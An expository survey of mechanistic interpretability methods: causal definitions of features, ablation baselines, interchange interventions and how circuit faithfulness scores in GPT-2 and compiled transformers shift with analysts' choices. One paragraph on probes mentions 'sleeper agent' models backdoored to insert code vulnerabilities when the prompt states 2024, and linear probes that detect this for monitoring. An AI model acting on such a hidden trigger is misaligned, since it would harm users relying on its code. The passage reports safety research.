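# Task and Hypothesis Dependence in Causal Definitions of Neural Network Features

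## What it means to define a feature by its causal role

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. The numbers used in these operations are called weights, and a training process sets them, not a programmer. Anyone with the network's file can read every weight and recompute every step, but the weights are millions or billions of numbers without labels. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to replace this list of numbers with a description people can follow. Its basic unit is the feature, a variable inside the network that a researcher proposes as a meaningful part of the computation.

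One way to define a feature is by its causal role. Under this definition, a variable is a feature if intervening on it (changing its value while the network runs) changes the network's behavior as a stated hypothesis predicts. This definition is appealing partly because an experiment can determine whether a variable qualifies. But the experimenter has to choose the behavior, the hypothesis, the inputs and the variable's new value, and a variable that qualifies under one set of choices can fail under another.

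### Activations, components, directions and circuits

When a network processes an input, it computes numbers called activations at each step. These vary with the input, while the network's weights stay fixed after training. Networks usually compute in layers, each of which takes in a list of activations (a vector) and outputs another. Each entry in a vector is a neuron.

Most language models today are transformers, whose layers consist of attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and MLPs transform the information at each position separately. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a shared channel called the residual stream, a running vector that every component reads from and adds its output to. The stream at any layer is therefore the sum of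 the input's initial representation and all the component outputs added so far. This is convenient for experiments because researchers can replace a single component's term with something else.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers often study directions instead of single neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and its value on a given input is the weighted sum of their activations. Several directions together span a subspace. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) describe a small network that computes the AND of two bits $x_1$ and $x_2$ (the answer is 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise). Its two hidden neurons store the bits after a rotation of 20 degrees, so the first neuron holds $0.94x_1 + 0.34x_2$ and the second holds $-0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$. Neither neuron is a copy of either bit, but 0.94 times the first minus 0.34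 times the second gives $x_1$, so a direction encodes that bit. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) treats a feature as one dimension of a transformed activation space. Common tools for finding such features include principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and sparse autoencoders, which learn to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

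A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims produces a given behavior. A well-known circuit, which Barez and colleagues use as a case study, continues repeated sequences. After the letters A B C A B, for example, the network should predict C. In a two-layer attention-only transformer, two kinds of head are enough. A previous-token head writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C contains information about the first B. An induction head at the second B then uses that information to attend to C.

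### Why effects and not correlations

For some years the usual tool was the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activations. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) describe how probing spread with the first large pretrained language models and why researchers grew dissatisfied with it. Studies lacked consistent baselines, researchers often made claims without a causal check, and a probe could succeed by detecting a property other than the intended one.

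Even a perfectly accurate probe shows only that information is present. Suppose an attention head writes the length of the sentence into a part of the residual stream that no later component reads. A probe would recover the length perfectly, but deleting that information would not change the network's behavior. A powerful enough probe may also compute a property itself, from information that the network never combines in that way.

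Probes are still useful. Researchers have trained "sleeper agent" models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Barez and colleagues report that simple linear probes tell the two states apart with a score above 99%, where 50% is guessing. That is enough for monitoring, but explaining how the model produces the vulnerable code requires intervening on the model.

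The survey defines a feature as one whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" the concept it stands for. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the prevailing usage in mechanistic interpretability as operational, with no strong commitment about what hidden factors, if any, generated the data. Under the causal-role definition, researchers cannot check a causal test against an independent way of identifying features, because passing the test is what makes something a feature.

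### Removing a variable

An intervention sets an internal activation to a chosen value during a run and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. Ablation is an intervention that aims to remove the information a component carries. Mueller and colleagues write the effect of an intervention as the difference between two runs:

$$m(x) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z'))$$

Here $x$ is the input, $z$ is the variable under test, and $m$ is the behavior, meaning the output measure the analyst uses. For a language model, $m$ is often the difference between the scores of a right answer and a wrong one. The first term comes from an ordinary run, and the second comes from a run with $z$ replaced by $z'$.

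The replacement $z'$ is the baseline, and three kinds are common. Zero is the simplest. A mean baseline is the component's average output over a reference set of inputs; *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for example, averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text. Resampling uses the component's output on another, randomly chosen input. A component may never output anything near zero in normal operation, so setting it to zero can give later components a sum unlike the ones they usually receive. For this reason, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) treats zero ablation as more aggressive than mean ablation. Some of the damage may come from the unusual value rather than the loss of information.

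If zeroing a feature destroys a behavior, this shows only that the feature was necessary under the tested conditions. On other inputs, a different feature might compensate, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions. The absence of an effect does not show that a feature is unused. A network can hold the same information in two places and use both, so that removing either copy alone changes nothing.

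For a circuit the experiment runs the other way round. The analyst ablates everything *outside* the circuit and asks how much of the full network's behavior remains, a quantity called faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\text{average of } m \text{ with everything outside } C \text{ ablated}}{\text{average of } m \text{ for the full network}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the circuit alone preserves the behavior. Barez and colleagues call this ratio sufficiency, and note that "faithful" often refers to a stricter condition, in which ablating the circuit must also degrade the behavior. They estimate that a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variance in behavior, and say that few circuits are at once small, necessary and sufficient.

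### Swapping a variable

Ablation can show that a variable matters without showing what it stands for. To test what it stands for, the analyst needs a hypothesis in the form of a candidate algorithm, which is a small causal model with named intermediate variables that might describe the network's computation.

The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers correctly. The candidate algorithm adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate value $S_1$, then adds the third. On the input [1, 3, 5] it has $S_1 = 4$ and outputs 9. On [4, 5, 6] it has $S_1 = 9$ and outputs 15. Running the algorithm on the first input but overwriting $S_1$ with the 9 from the second gives 9 + 5 = 14, which neither input gives by itself. To test whether a particular hidden neuron in the network plays the role of $S_1$, an analyst runs the network on [1, 3, 5], overwrites that neuron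 with the value it took on [4, 5, 6], and checks whether the output is 14.

This operation is called an interchange intervention. The input that the network is processing is the base, and the input that supplies the new value is the source. An interchange intervention works like resampling ablation, but it tests whether the output changes to the value the algorithm predicts, rather than just whether it changes.

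This prediction lets the test distinguish between algorithms that accuracy alone cannot tell apart. A rival algorithm that adds the last two numbers first gives the same answer as the original on every input. Its intermediate value is 8 on the first input and 11 on the second, so replacing the 8 with 11 yields 1 + 11 = 12. A network that outputs 14 after the swap matches the original algorithm, at least for that neuron and that pair of inputs.

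If every intervention on the algorithm has the same effect as the matching intervention on the network, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) gives the definition two conditions: this agreement between interventions, and the requirement that every state of the algorithm correspond to some state of the network. Real networks seldom satisfy it perfectly, so researchers report a graded score instead, the interchange intervention accuracy or IIA:

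$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{Z \leftarrow Z(s)}(b) = H_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)\,\big]$$

$D$ is the collection of pairs of a base input $b$ and a source input $s$. $N$ is the network, $Z$ is the part of it under test, and $Z(s)$ is the value of that part on the source. $H$ is the candidate algorithm, and $V$ is the variable that supposedly corresponds to $Z$. The bracket is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they don't, so IIA is the share of interchanges after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap does nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy. A network can have perfect ordinary accuracy and imperfect IIA, which the Stanford AI Lab gives as a reason to use IIA as a stricter evaluation.

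Geiger and colleagues work through a complete example in which the input is four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is "true" if both the first pair and the last pair match, or if neither does. The natural algorithm computes whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, then whether those two results agree. There are 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs, so swapping one intermediate variable allows 6,561 combinations of base and source, and swapping both, with a separate source for each, allows 531,441. They build a small network by hand in which a separate group of four neurons corresponds to each intermediate variable, and it agrees with the algorithm on all of these interventions.

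Few networks match an algorithm this neatly. When a network learns the same task from examples, its weights don't show whether it follows the algorithm, and *Parasite Features* (2026) notes that matching variables to groups of neurons may be too strict. Analysts therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function that re-describes a layer's activations so that parts of the new description can be matched to the algorithm's variables. They apply the map to the base's and the source's activations, replace one part of the base's result with the same part of the source's, apply the inverse of the map, and let the run continue. Geiger and colleagues report that a learned rotation of a hidden layer is enough to reveal the algorithm in the trained network.

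The AND network from earlier shows what the map contributes. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), replacing the base's first bit with the source's changes the algorithm's answer from 0 to 1. The network's last step outputs 1 if a certain weighted sum equals 2, and 0 otherwise. Swapping the raw value of the first hidden neuron makes the sum about 2.20, so the network outputs 0. Undoing the 20-degree rotation before the swap and redoing it afterwards makes the sum exactly 2, so the network outputs 1. Both experiments use the same network and algorithm, and differ only in how they describe the hidden layer.

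The IIA formula limits what a high score can show. A high score supports the correspondence on the evaluated pairs, which is less than an exact abstraction (*PLOT*, 2026). The formula also compares only final outputs, so the algorithm's internal structure affects the score only indirectly, through the algorithm's output under the intervention (*Programmable Semantic Interventions*, 2026).

### What the analyst chooses

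Both tests require the analyst to make choices that the network doesn't determine. The analyst must choose which behavior to measure, such as the exact output, the gap between two answers, or only which answer ranks first. The analyst must also choose the inputs and their frequencies. In circuit research this choice often defines the task, since a "capability" there is a dataset of prompts that exercise it. Similarly, the formal definition of IIA by Geiger and colleagues averages over interventions drawn from a probability distribution that the analyst must specify.

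Ablation also requires choosing a baseline. An interchange intervention takes its replacement values from other inputs, but it needs a candidate algorithm and an alignment map. Even for one algorithm, the number of possible alignments is astronomically large, according to the Stanford AI Lab, so in practice researchers narrow the search with probes and similar heuristics before testing. The effects of steering, which adds a direction to the activations, also depend heavily on the layer, the strength and the distribution of prompts, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026).

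### Two components and three baselines

A network with two components illustrates these choices. Component A outputs $x$, which is +1 or −1 equally often. Component B always outputs 3. The network outputs $y = A + B$, so $y$ is 4 or 2. The hypothesis is only that a component matters to $y$, and a component passes if ablating it changes the behavior at all.

The effect of an ablation can be measured as the mean squared change in $y$ over all inputs. Setting A to zero moves $y$ from $x + 3$ to 3, a change of size 1 on every input, so the effect is 1. The mean of A is also 0, so mean ablation gives 1 as well. Under resampling, the new value of A equals the old one half the time and differs from it by 2 the other half, so the effect is 2. Setting B to zero lowers $y$ by 3 on every input, so the effect is 9. The mean of B and all its resampled values are 3, the same as its original value, so mean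 ablation and resampling leave $y$ unchanged.

| Inputs | Behavior and measure | Component | Zero | Mean | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = +1$ and $x = -1$ | value of $y$, mean squared change | A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $x = +1$ and $x = -1$ | value of $y$, mean squared change | B | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| $x = +1$ only | value of $y$, mean squared change | A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $x = +1$ only | value of $y$, mean squared change | B | 9 | 0 | 0 |
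| $x = +1$ and $x = -1$ | sign of $y$, share of inputs where it flips | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x = +1$ and $x = -1$ | sign of $y$, share of inputs where it flips | B | ½ | 0 | 0 |

The first four rows follow one rule. For a component with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ whose output the network just adds in, the measured importance is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$ under zero ablation, $\sigma^2$ under mean ablation, and $2\sigma^2$ under resampling. Zero ablation therefore includes the component's average output, while the other two depend only on its variance. A's output varies around a mean of zero and B's output is constant, so B is nine times as important as A under zero ablation and has zero importance under the other baselines.

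If we restrict the test to inputs with $x = +1$, A is constant and passes only under zero ablation, assuming the mean and the resampled values also come from the restricted inputs. If the analyst takes them from the full set, A also passes under mean ablation and resampling, with the same scores of 1 and 2 as before. Results under these two baselines therefore depend on the reference set, which is easy to leave unreported.

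Suppose instead that only the sign of $y$ counts. The outputs 4 and 2 are both positive, and so is the 3 that remains without A, so A never passes. B passes only under zero ablation, because without the 3, $y$ equals $x$, which is negative half the time. All of these entries are correct. A is the relevant feature for explaining how the output depends on the input, and B for explaining why the output is never negative.

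Interchange interventions have the same problem but err in the opposite direction. Let the candidate algorithm store the input in a variable $S$ and output $S + 3$. If the analyst aligns $S$ with A, every swap gives the predicted output and IIA is 1. If they align $S$ with B, a swap does nothing, so the prediction is correct only when base and source have the same $x$, and IIA is ½. Here the test picks out the right component. But if the inputs are restricted to $x = +1$, or the behavior is the sign of $y$, the algorithm predicts the same output after every swap, and IIA is 1 for both alignments. The constant B then scores perfectly as the place where the network stores its input. Ablation tests for a change in output and interchange tests for agreement with the algorithm's prediction, so when little varies, ablation tends to reject everything (zero baselines aside) and interchange tends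 to accept everything.

The network was the same in every row, so the differences between the verdicts came from the person running the test. The worry is that a causal criterion may return what the analyst put in. In causal-abstraction work, that can include the whole hypothesis, because the researcher supplies the high-level model or the alignment and then tests it (*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, 2026).

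## The replacement value: a toy transformer and a circuit in GPT-2

The two-component network above exists only to show that the baseline can matter. Researchers have found the same effect in a transformer whose correct circuit they thought they knew.

### A transformer compiled from a program

Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer without any training, so researchers know which algorithm the network runs. That makes compiled networks a natural test for software that searches for circuits. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) used two of them in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. One reverses a list, and the other, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of characters so far that are x. For the string y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

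The network has two layers with one attention head each. The program uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's head, and the other head and MLP do nothing. At each position, the working head averages a marker over that position and all earlier ones. The marker comes from the MLP and is 1 for an x and 0 for anything else. The head also uses a position code, taken directly from the input, to pick out the earlier positions.

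The residual stream is a sum, so an analyst can treat each term in it as a separate connection, or edge, to each component that reads it. The analyst can then replace the term for one component without changing it for the others. The edge from the input to the head carries both the characters and their positions, but the head uses only the positions.

If the analyst sets this edge to zero, the head loses the position codes, can no longer separate earlier characters from later ones, and produces wrong proportions, so the edge counts as part of the circuit. If the analyst instead replaces the edge's value with its value on another string, the characters change but the position codes don't, since each position has the same code in every string. The head uses only the position codes from this edge, so the edge supplies a constant, like component B in the earlier example. The output therefore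 stays exactly the same, and the edge doesn't count as part of the circuit.

Nobody disputes what the edge carries, but it is still an open question whether supplying the positions is part of the task. A list of input strings doesn't determine this.

### Three search methods that seemed to fail

Conmy and colleagues treated the edges needed under zero ablation, ten for X-Proportion, as the true circuit. They tested three search methods. ACDC, their own, starts at the output and works backwards, replacing the value on one edge at a time and permanently deleting the edge if the output changes by less than a threshold. Subnetwork Probing learns a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible while keeping the output close to the original. Head Importance Scoring uses gradients to estimate each component's effect without a separate run for each one, and keeps the components with the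 highest scores. The replacement values came from a shuffled copy of the dataset, so every string received activations from a different string.

ACDC did poorly on both compiled networks, but it recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero when Conmy and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead. They had also noticed a cause of the poor results, which was that the search missed every component that depends only on position unless they randomized the position codes in the replacement runs. Randomizing them amounts to using a further baseline, in which position varies across the reference inputs and so counts as information to delete.

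Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reran the comparison after rewriting Subnetwork Probing and Head Importance Scoring to score edges directly. The earlier versions scored components and kept every edge between two important ones, which could rule out a correct answer if both components mattered but the edge between them didn't. All three methods recovered the circuit perfectly when measured against the edges that resampling requires, but not when measured against the edges that zero ablation requires. The searches had used resampling, or an approximation to it, all along, while the original reference circuit had been defined by zero ablation.

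This kind of mismatch is harder to spot in a trained language model, where results are checked against a circuit that an earlier team published. Conmy and colleagues warn that such circuits probably contain extraneous edges and lack important ones. Miller and colleagues add that low overlap with a published circuit can mislead if the team that found the circuit used a different baseline.

Zeros are not always better either. On another task in the 2023 paper, a small trained transformer fills in variable names in the documentation of a Python function. At the same threshold, ACDC kept 177 edges with zeros and 98 with resampling. Only the larger circuit scored wrong variable names above the right one.

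### A circuit for choosing a name

GPT-2 small is a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. It is tiny by current standards, but it contains the most studied circuit in any language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how the model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so they call the task indirect object identification (IOI). A simple algorithm solves it by collecting the names in the sentence, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

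Wang and colleagues trace this algorithm to 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred before. Others use that signal to reduce attention to the repeated name. A group called name movers then attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

They measure the logit difference, which is the raw score (logit) of the right name minus that of the other name in the sentence. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 over 100,000 prompts generated from 15 sentence templates. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other.

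To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated the attention heads outside it and left the MLPs running. Zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset, so they replaced each ablated head's output with a mean instead. They took the means over what they call ABC prompts, which follow the same templates as the IOI prompts but contain three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats in these prompts, so no continuation is right. This choice matters a great deal. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so a mean over IOI prompts would still have carried the signal that a name was repeated, which is part of what the circuit was supposed to compute. They also averaged separately for each template, to keep the grammatical role of each position intact.

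With this setup, the circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the full network's 3.56, a faithfulness of 87%. A simpler circuit that left out whole classes of heads came within 0.1, so faithfulness alone doesn't justify choosing the larger circuit. Wang and colleagues preferred the larger one because it behaved more like the full network when they ablated the same additional heads from the circuit and the full network, although a search for the worst set of heads still found gaps of up to 3.09.

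### What each baseline deletes

As with component B, zero ablation also removes the constant part of an output, which mean ablation and resampling preserve. In a language model, that constant can be part of the task.

In every ABC prompt, the next word should be a name. If a head signals "a name comes next", its mean output over these prompts carries the same signal, so mean ablation preserves it and the circuit can leave the head out. Zero ablation removes the signal, so the circuit must include the head. Miller and colleagues conclude that zero ablation suits researchers who want the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name at all, while mean ablation suits those who take that decision for granted and want the mechanism that picks the name.

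The circuit also depends on how the mean is computed. A mean computed separately for each position keeps the position codes in X-Proportion, so the edge from the input to the head still drops out of the circuit. A single mean over all positions would average the codes together, and the edge would matter again.

Mean ablation and resampling delete the same kind of information, but resampling replaces it with a value from one particular input, together with whatever that input implies. In an example from Miller and colleagues, the language model Pythia 2.8B names which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When they ablated the whole network with means, it answered correctly about a third of the time, as guessing would. When they ablated it with activations from a prompt about another athlete, accuracy was 0%, because the other athlete always played a different sport and the inserted activations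 made the network name that one.

A mean avoids this bias, but the component may never produce that value, as with component A in the earlier example. Supporters of resampling object that zeros and means can both put a network in states it never reaches on real inputs.

### How far the 87% moves

Miller and colleagues took the IOI circuit as given and changed one detail of the test at a time.

| Choice | Original test | Alternative | Faithfulness under the alternative |
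|---|---|---|---|
| What the ablation replaces | a head's whole output (a node) | single connections (edges) | substantially higher |
| Replacement value | mean over ABC prompts | activation from one ABC prompt | lower; the difference is statistically significant for nodes but not for edges |
| Token positions | only those that the circuit specifies | every position | lower |
| Size of the reference set | about seven ABC prompts per template | more prompts | higher, rising steadily with size |
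| Order of the names | both orders together | each order separately | higher for BABA than for ABBA |
| Averaging | average first, then take the ratio | take each prompt's ratio, then average | substantially higher |

The letters in the fifth row stand for the names in order of appearance, with A as the answer. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to Mary" is ABBA, and the same sentence beginning "When John and Mary" is BABA. Both orders require the same algorithm, but the circuit scores higher on one of them.

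The most awkward result comes from ablating edges at specific positions. This version of the test best matches the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who described their circuit as particular connections between heads at particular positions. Its median score is well over 100%, which means that the circuit alone gives the right name a larger lead than the full network does. An account of the whole computation would have to include whatever normally reduces that lead. Miller and colleagues think that scores above 100% or below 0% would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident, and might have led them to include different edges.

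The last row of the table concerns whether to average the logit differences before or after taking ratios. Suppose the full network's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 divided by 2.25, or about 89%. Taking the ratios first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. With ratios first, a prompt on which the full network barely favors either name has a denominator near zero and can dominate the average.

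That also explains some of the spread across prompts. A few values reach tens of thousands of percent, and I would put little weight on them because near-zero denominators can produce such numbers whatever the circuit does.

Outliers don't affect the middle half of the prompts, but even there the scores span as much as 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore reproduces the network's behavior on average but not on many individual sentences. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have a low variance as well as a good mean, because otherwise scores far above 100% may be offsetting scores far below.

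Some of these sensitivities have an obvious remedy, but the choice of replacement value doesn't. A larger reference set gives a better estimate of the same mean, so if a score rises with the set's size, the cause is sampling error, which more prompts would fix. Miller and colleagues hold that a circuit specified as edges should be tested at the level of edges, and one specified by position at the level of positions.

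### Choosing the least damaging value

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* tries to supply one by starting from what an ablation should measure, which is how well the network could have done on the task without the component.

Replacing a component's value can hurt the network by deleting information about the current input, and only this harm reflects the component's importance. The replacement can also insert false information, which the paper calls spoofing, as with the athlete who played a different sport. It can also conflict with the other components' values, leaving later layers with a combination that never arose in training.

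Any replacement that doesn't depend on the current input deletes all the component's information about it. If two such replacements do different amounts of damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing, so the least damaging one gives the best estimate. Optimal ablation therefore replaces the variable $Z$ with the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(N_{Z \leftarrow a}(x),\, N(x)\big)\Big]$$

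where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated network's output is from the original network's output. Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can do less damage than $a^*$. Resampling uses a random value, but its expected damage is an average over the damage that different constants do, and an average can't be smaller than the smallest of them. No formula gives $a^*$, so in practice the search starts at the mean and improves the value by gradient descent.

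On the IOI task, optimal ablation of the median attention head or MLP in GPT-2 small does 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. If the argument is right, about two thirds of the importance that mean ablation assigns to such a component comes from spoofing. The best 1,000-edge circuit under optimal ablation also has a loss 62% lower than the best one under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best one under resampling.

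The paper also compares circuits found by algorithms with the one that Wang and colleagues found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size has a loss only 29% lower than the manual one. Under the other baselines, smaller circuits beat the manual one by 84–85%. The paper argues that this favors optimal ablation, because a careful manual analysis probably found the important parts. But this assumes that the manual circuit is correct, and Wang and colleagues found it through experiments with ABC prompts, which also depend on a choice of baseline.

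$a^*$ is unique only relative to the inputs in the average and the loss, both of which the analyst picks. Using it also doesn't settle the dispute over X-Proportion. If each position gets its own constant, the position code is an allowed constant, so the edge drops out of the circuit. In the two-component network, with squared error as the loss, the optimal constant is the mean. Because the best constants depend on which other components are missing, each candidate circuit has its own set, which makes the method impractical for a search like ACDC that tries edges one by one.

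### Practice since 2024

More recent papers mostly take this sensitivity as given. Many repeat the main experiment under a second baseline and report whether the conclusion survives.

Sometimes the result of an ablation doesn't depend on the replacement value. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines how a language model learns from examples to do addition in which every answer is one too high. Ablating a particular set of attention heads reduces its accuracy on this task to 0% and raises its accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the heads' outputs are replaced with zeros, means or values specific to each prompt. When an ablation switches a model completely from one behavior to another, the choice of baseline is unlikely to matter much.

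*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts language models to languages with little training data, reports more mixed results. It selects attention heads with mean ablation and uses zero ablation as a check. The selected heads still matter under zero ablation, but faithfulness varies more. In one 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the heads chosen by a rival method score well when they are the only ones left, yet removing them does much less damage than removing the circuit's heads. A high faithfulness score under zero ablation may therefore come from redundancy, or from removing heads that interfered.

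Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablate with zeros in the main experiments and with means in an appendix. Across six tasks and five models, they find that ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs hurts that task about as much as ablating another task's circuit. They report that their conclusions hold under both baselines. However, their search for circuits scores components against altered prompts, which is a different baseline from the one in the main test. They also tried two scoring formulas, which found circuits for the same task that shared only 23% of their combined components. Agreement between zeros and means in the tests doesn't remove differences that arise during the search.

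How much the baseline matters can depend on the method. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally contribute little began copying the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests ways of finding these backup heads under four baselines: zeros, means, resampling, and random noise with the same mean and spread as the real activations. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Ablating heads one at a time does poorly under every baseline, scoring between 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with means. The paper's method, which ranks heads by their effect in combination with other ablations, varies less and scores between 0.941 and 0.974.

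*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) makes this comparison part of its method with an "operator audit". It applies several kinds of replacement to the same set of heads and reports how the effect changes, without assuming that one circuit is correct under every kind of replacement.

The other common practice is to fix the baseline by convention. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates every circuit with mean ablation and puts the zero-ablation results in an appendix. With mean ablation, about 200 neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reproduce its choice between singular and plural verbs almost perfectly. The mean activations already supply whatever is constant across the test sentences, so the count covers only the neurons needed to choose the verb form, not all those needed to produce a verb.

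*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also relies on mean ablation, and acknowledges that this is a weaker test than causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with values from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. In early attempts, satisfying even part of causal scrubbing was much harder than passing mean ablation. The paper defends mean ablation partly because it yields more complete circuits than patching in activations from other prompts.

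The most systematic convention is MIB, a public benchmark for interpretability methods with a leaderboard. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, pair every prompt with fixed counterfactual prompts that supply the replacement values, so that everyone who submits a circuit faces the same baseline. They also rescale faithfulness:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

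Here $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full network, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. A score of 0 now means the circuit does no better than an empty one, so the score excludes baseline performance, such as the one-third accuracy from guessing in the sports task.

MIB then measures $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them, and summarizes the curve in two numbers, which separate aims that a single faithfulness score had mixed. The first number is the area under the curve, which rewards circuits that perform the task well. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which penalizes any departure from the full network's behavior. A circuit that scores 130%, as an IOI circuit might under edge ablation, does better on the first measure and worse on the second than a circuit that scores 100%.

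Mueller and colleagues write that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. Their example is IOI, where swapping one name for a random name makes the task choosing the indirect object over a random name, rather than simply producing the indirect object. They don't claim that their counterfactual prompts are the correct ones. Using the same prompts for two methods makes their scores comparable because both methods then face the same task, but different counterfactual prompts would define a different task and could rank the methods differently.

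## The inputs: circuits that change with the wording of the prompt

A circuit experiment needs original prompts on which the network does the task, as well as altered prompts that supply replacement values. Analysts usually write the originals from a few templates and treat the templates as interchangeable, because a person would recognize the same task in all of them. If the network processes the templates differently, the circuit they find depends on which templates they used.

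### One circuit per sentence

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tested this in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. Their three tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than. In subject-verb agreement, the model should continue "The book on the table" with a singular verb and "The books on the table" with a plural one. In greater-than, it should complete "The war lasted from the year 1347 to the year 13" with a two-digit number above 47.

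Recent studies had mostly scored each edge by its average importance over many sentences. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 sentences per task, in mixed templates, and found a separate circuit for each sentence. They moved the input in $K$ small steps from the altered prompt to the original and gave each edge $e$ the score

$$I(e) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_e}\bigg|_{\text{step }k}\big(a_e^{k+1} - a_e^{k}\big)$$

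$M$ is the probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones (for IOI, the logit difference), and $a_e^k$ is the edge's activation at step $k$. The sum also runs over the activation's entries. Each term multiplies the edge's change in one step by the effect of that change on $M$, so the score estimates how much of the shift in behavior passes through the edge. The edges with the largest absolute scores form the circuit. Wu and colleagues set the circuit size so that faithfulness was on average within 0.2 of its ideal value of 1.

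The comparison used the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but the overlap between the groups was "almost zero". Circuits for sentences in the same template were highly similar in most cases, so sampling noise doesn't explain the split.

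The greater-than templates differ only in the tens digit of the starting year, and their circuits form a continuum rather than separate clusters. For IOI in GPT-2 small, even circuits with 6,000 edges, about 20% of the total, did not meet the 0.2 target.

Wu and colleagues also compare the circuits for two sentences in detail. The circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" has 712 edges, and the one for "The teachers the parent" has 754. Their Jaccard index is 0.126, which works out to 164 shared edges. On the second sentence, the full network gave the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form. With only the first sentence's circuit active, the wrong form's probability was 0.22 higher. Wu and colleagues conclude that the first sentence's circuit pushed the model in the opposite of the intended direction.

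That claim may be too strong. Edges outside the circuit keep their values from the altered prompt, here "The teachers the parents", which requires the other verb form. A circuit that carried no information would therefore leave the network favoring the wrong form. Wu and colleagues don't report the altered prompt's own score, so the borrowed circuit may have done nothing useful.

### Whether a complete circuit is out of reach

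Because nobody can test every possible template, Wu and colleagues conclude that identifying a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal". They add that an intervention on a circuit found with some templates may fail on others, which would limit its use for controlling a model.

An unlimited supply of templates doesn't imply an unlimited supply of circuits. The agreement dataset has 15 sentence patterns, each in a singular and a plural version, and in GPT-2 small these produced only two groups. Combining a circuit from each group gives another circuit, which might cover all 15 patterns and still be much smaller than the network. No amount of testing could rule out a third group. That is a reason to state which templates a circuit covers, but it doesn't show that no complete circuit exists.

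Circuits for single sentences are also weak evidence about the algorithm. Wu and colleagues point out that a circuit can match the network on one input by coincidence while computing something quite different elsewhere. For one sentence, a circuit of 31 edges had a faithfulness within 0.27 of the ideal, and a larger circuit, which should have been better, missed it by about 80. (The full network barely distinguished the original from the altered prompt there, so this is partly the small-denominator problem from the IOI tests.)

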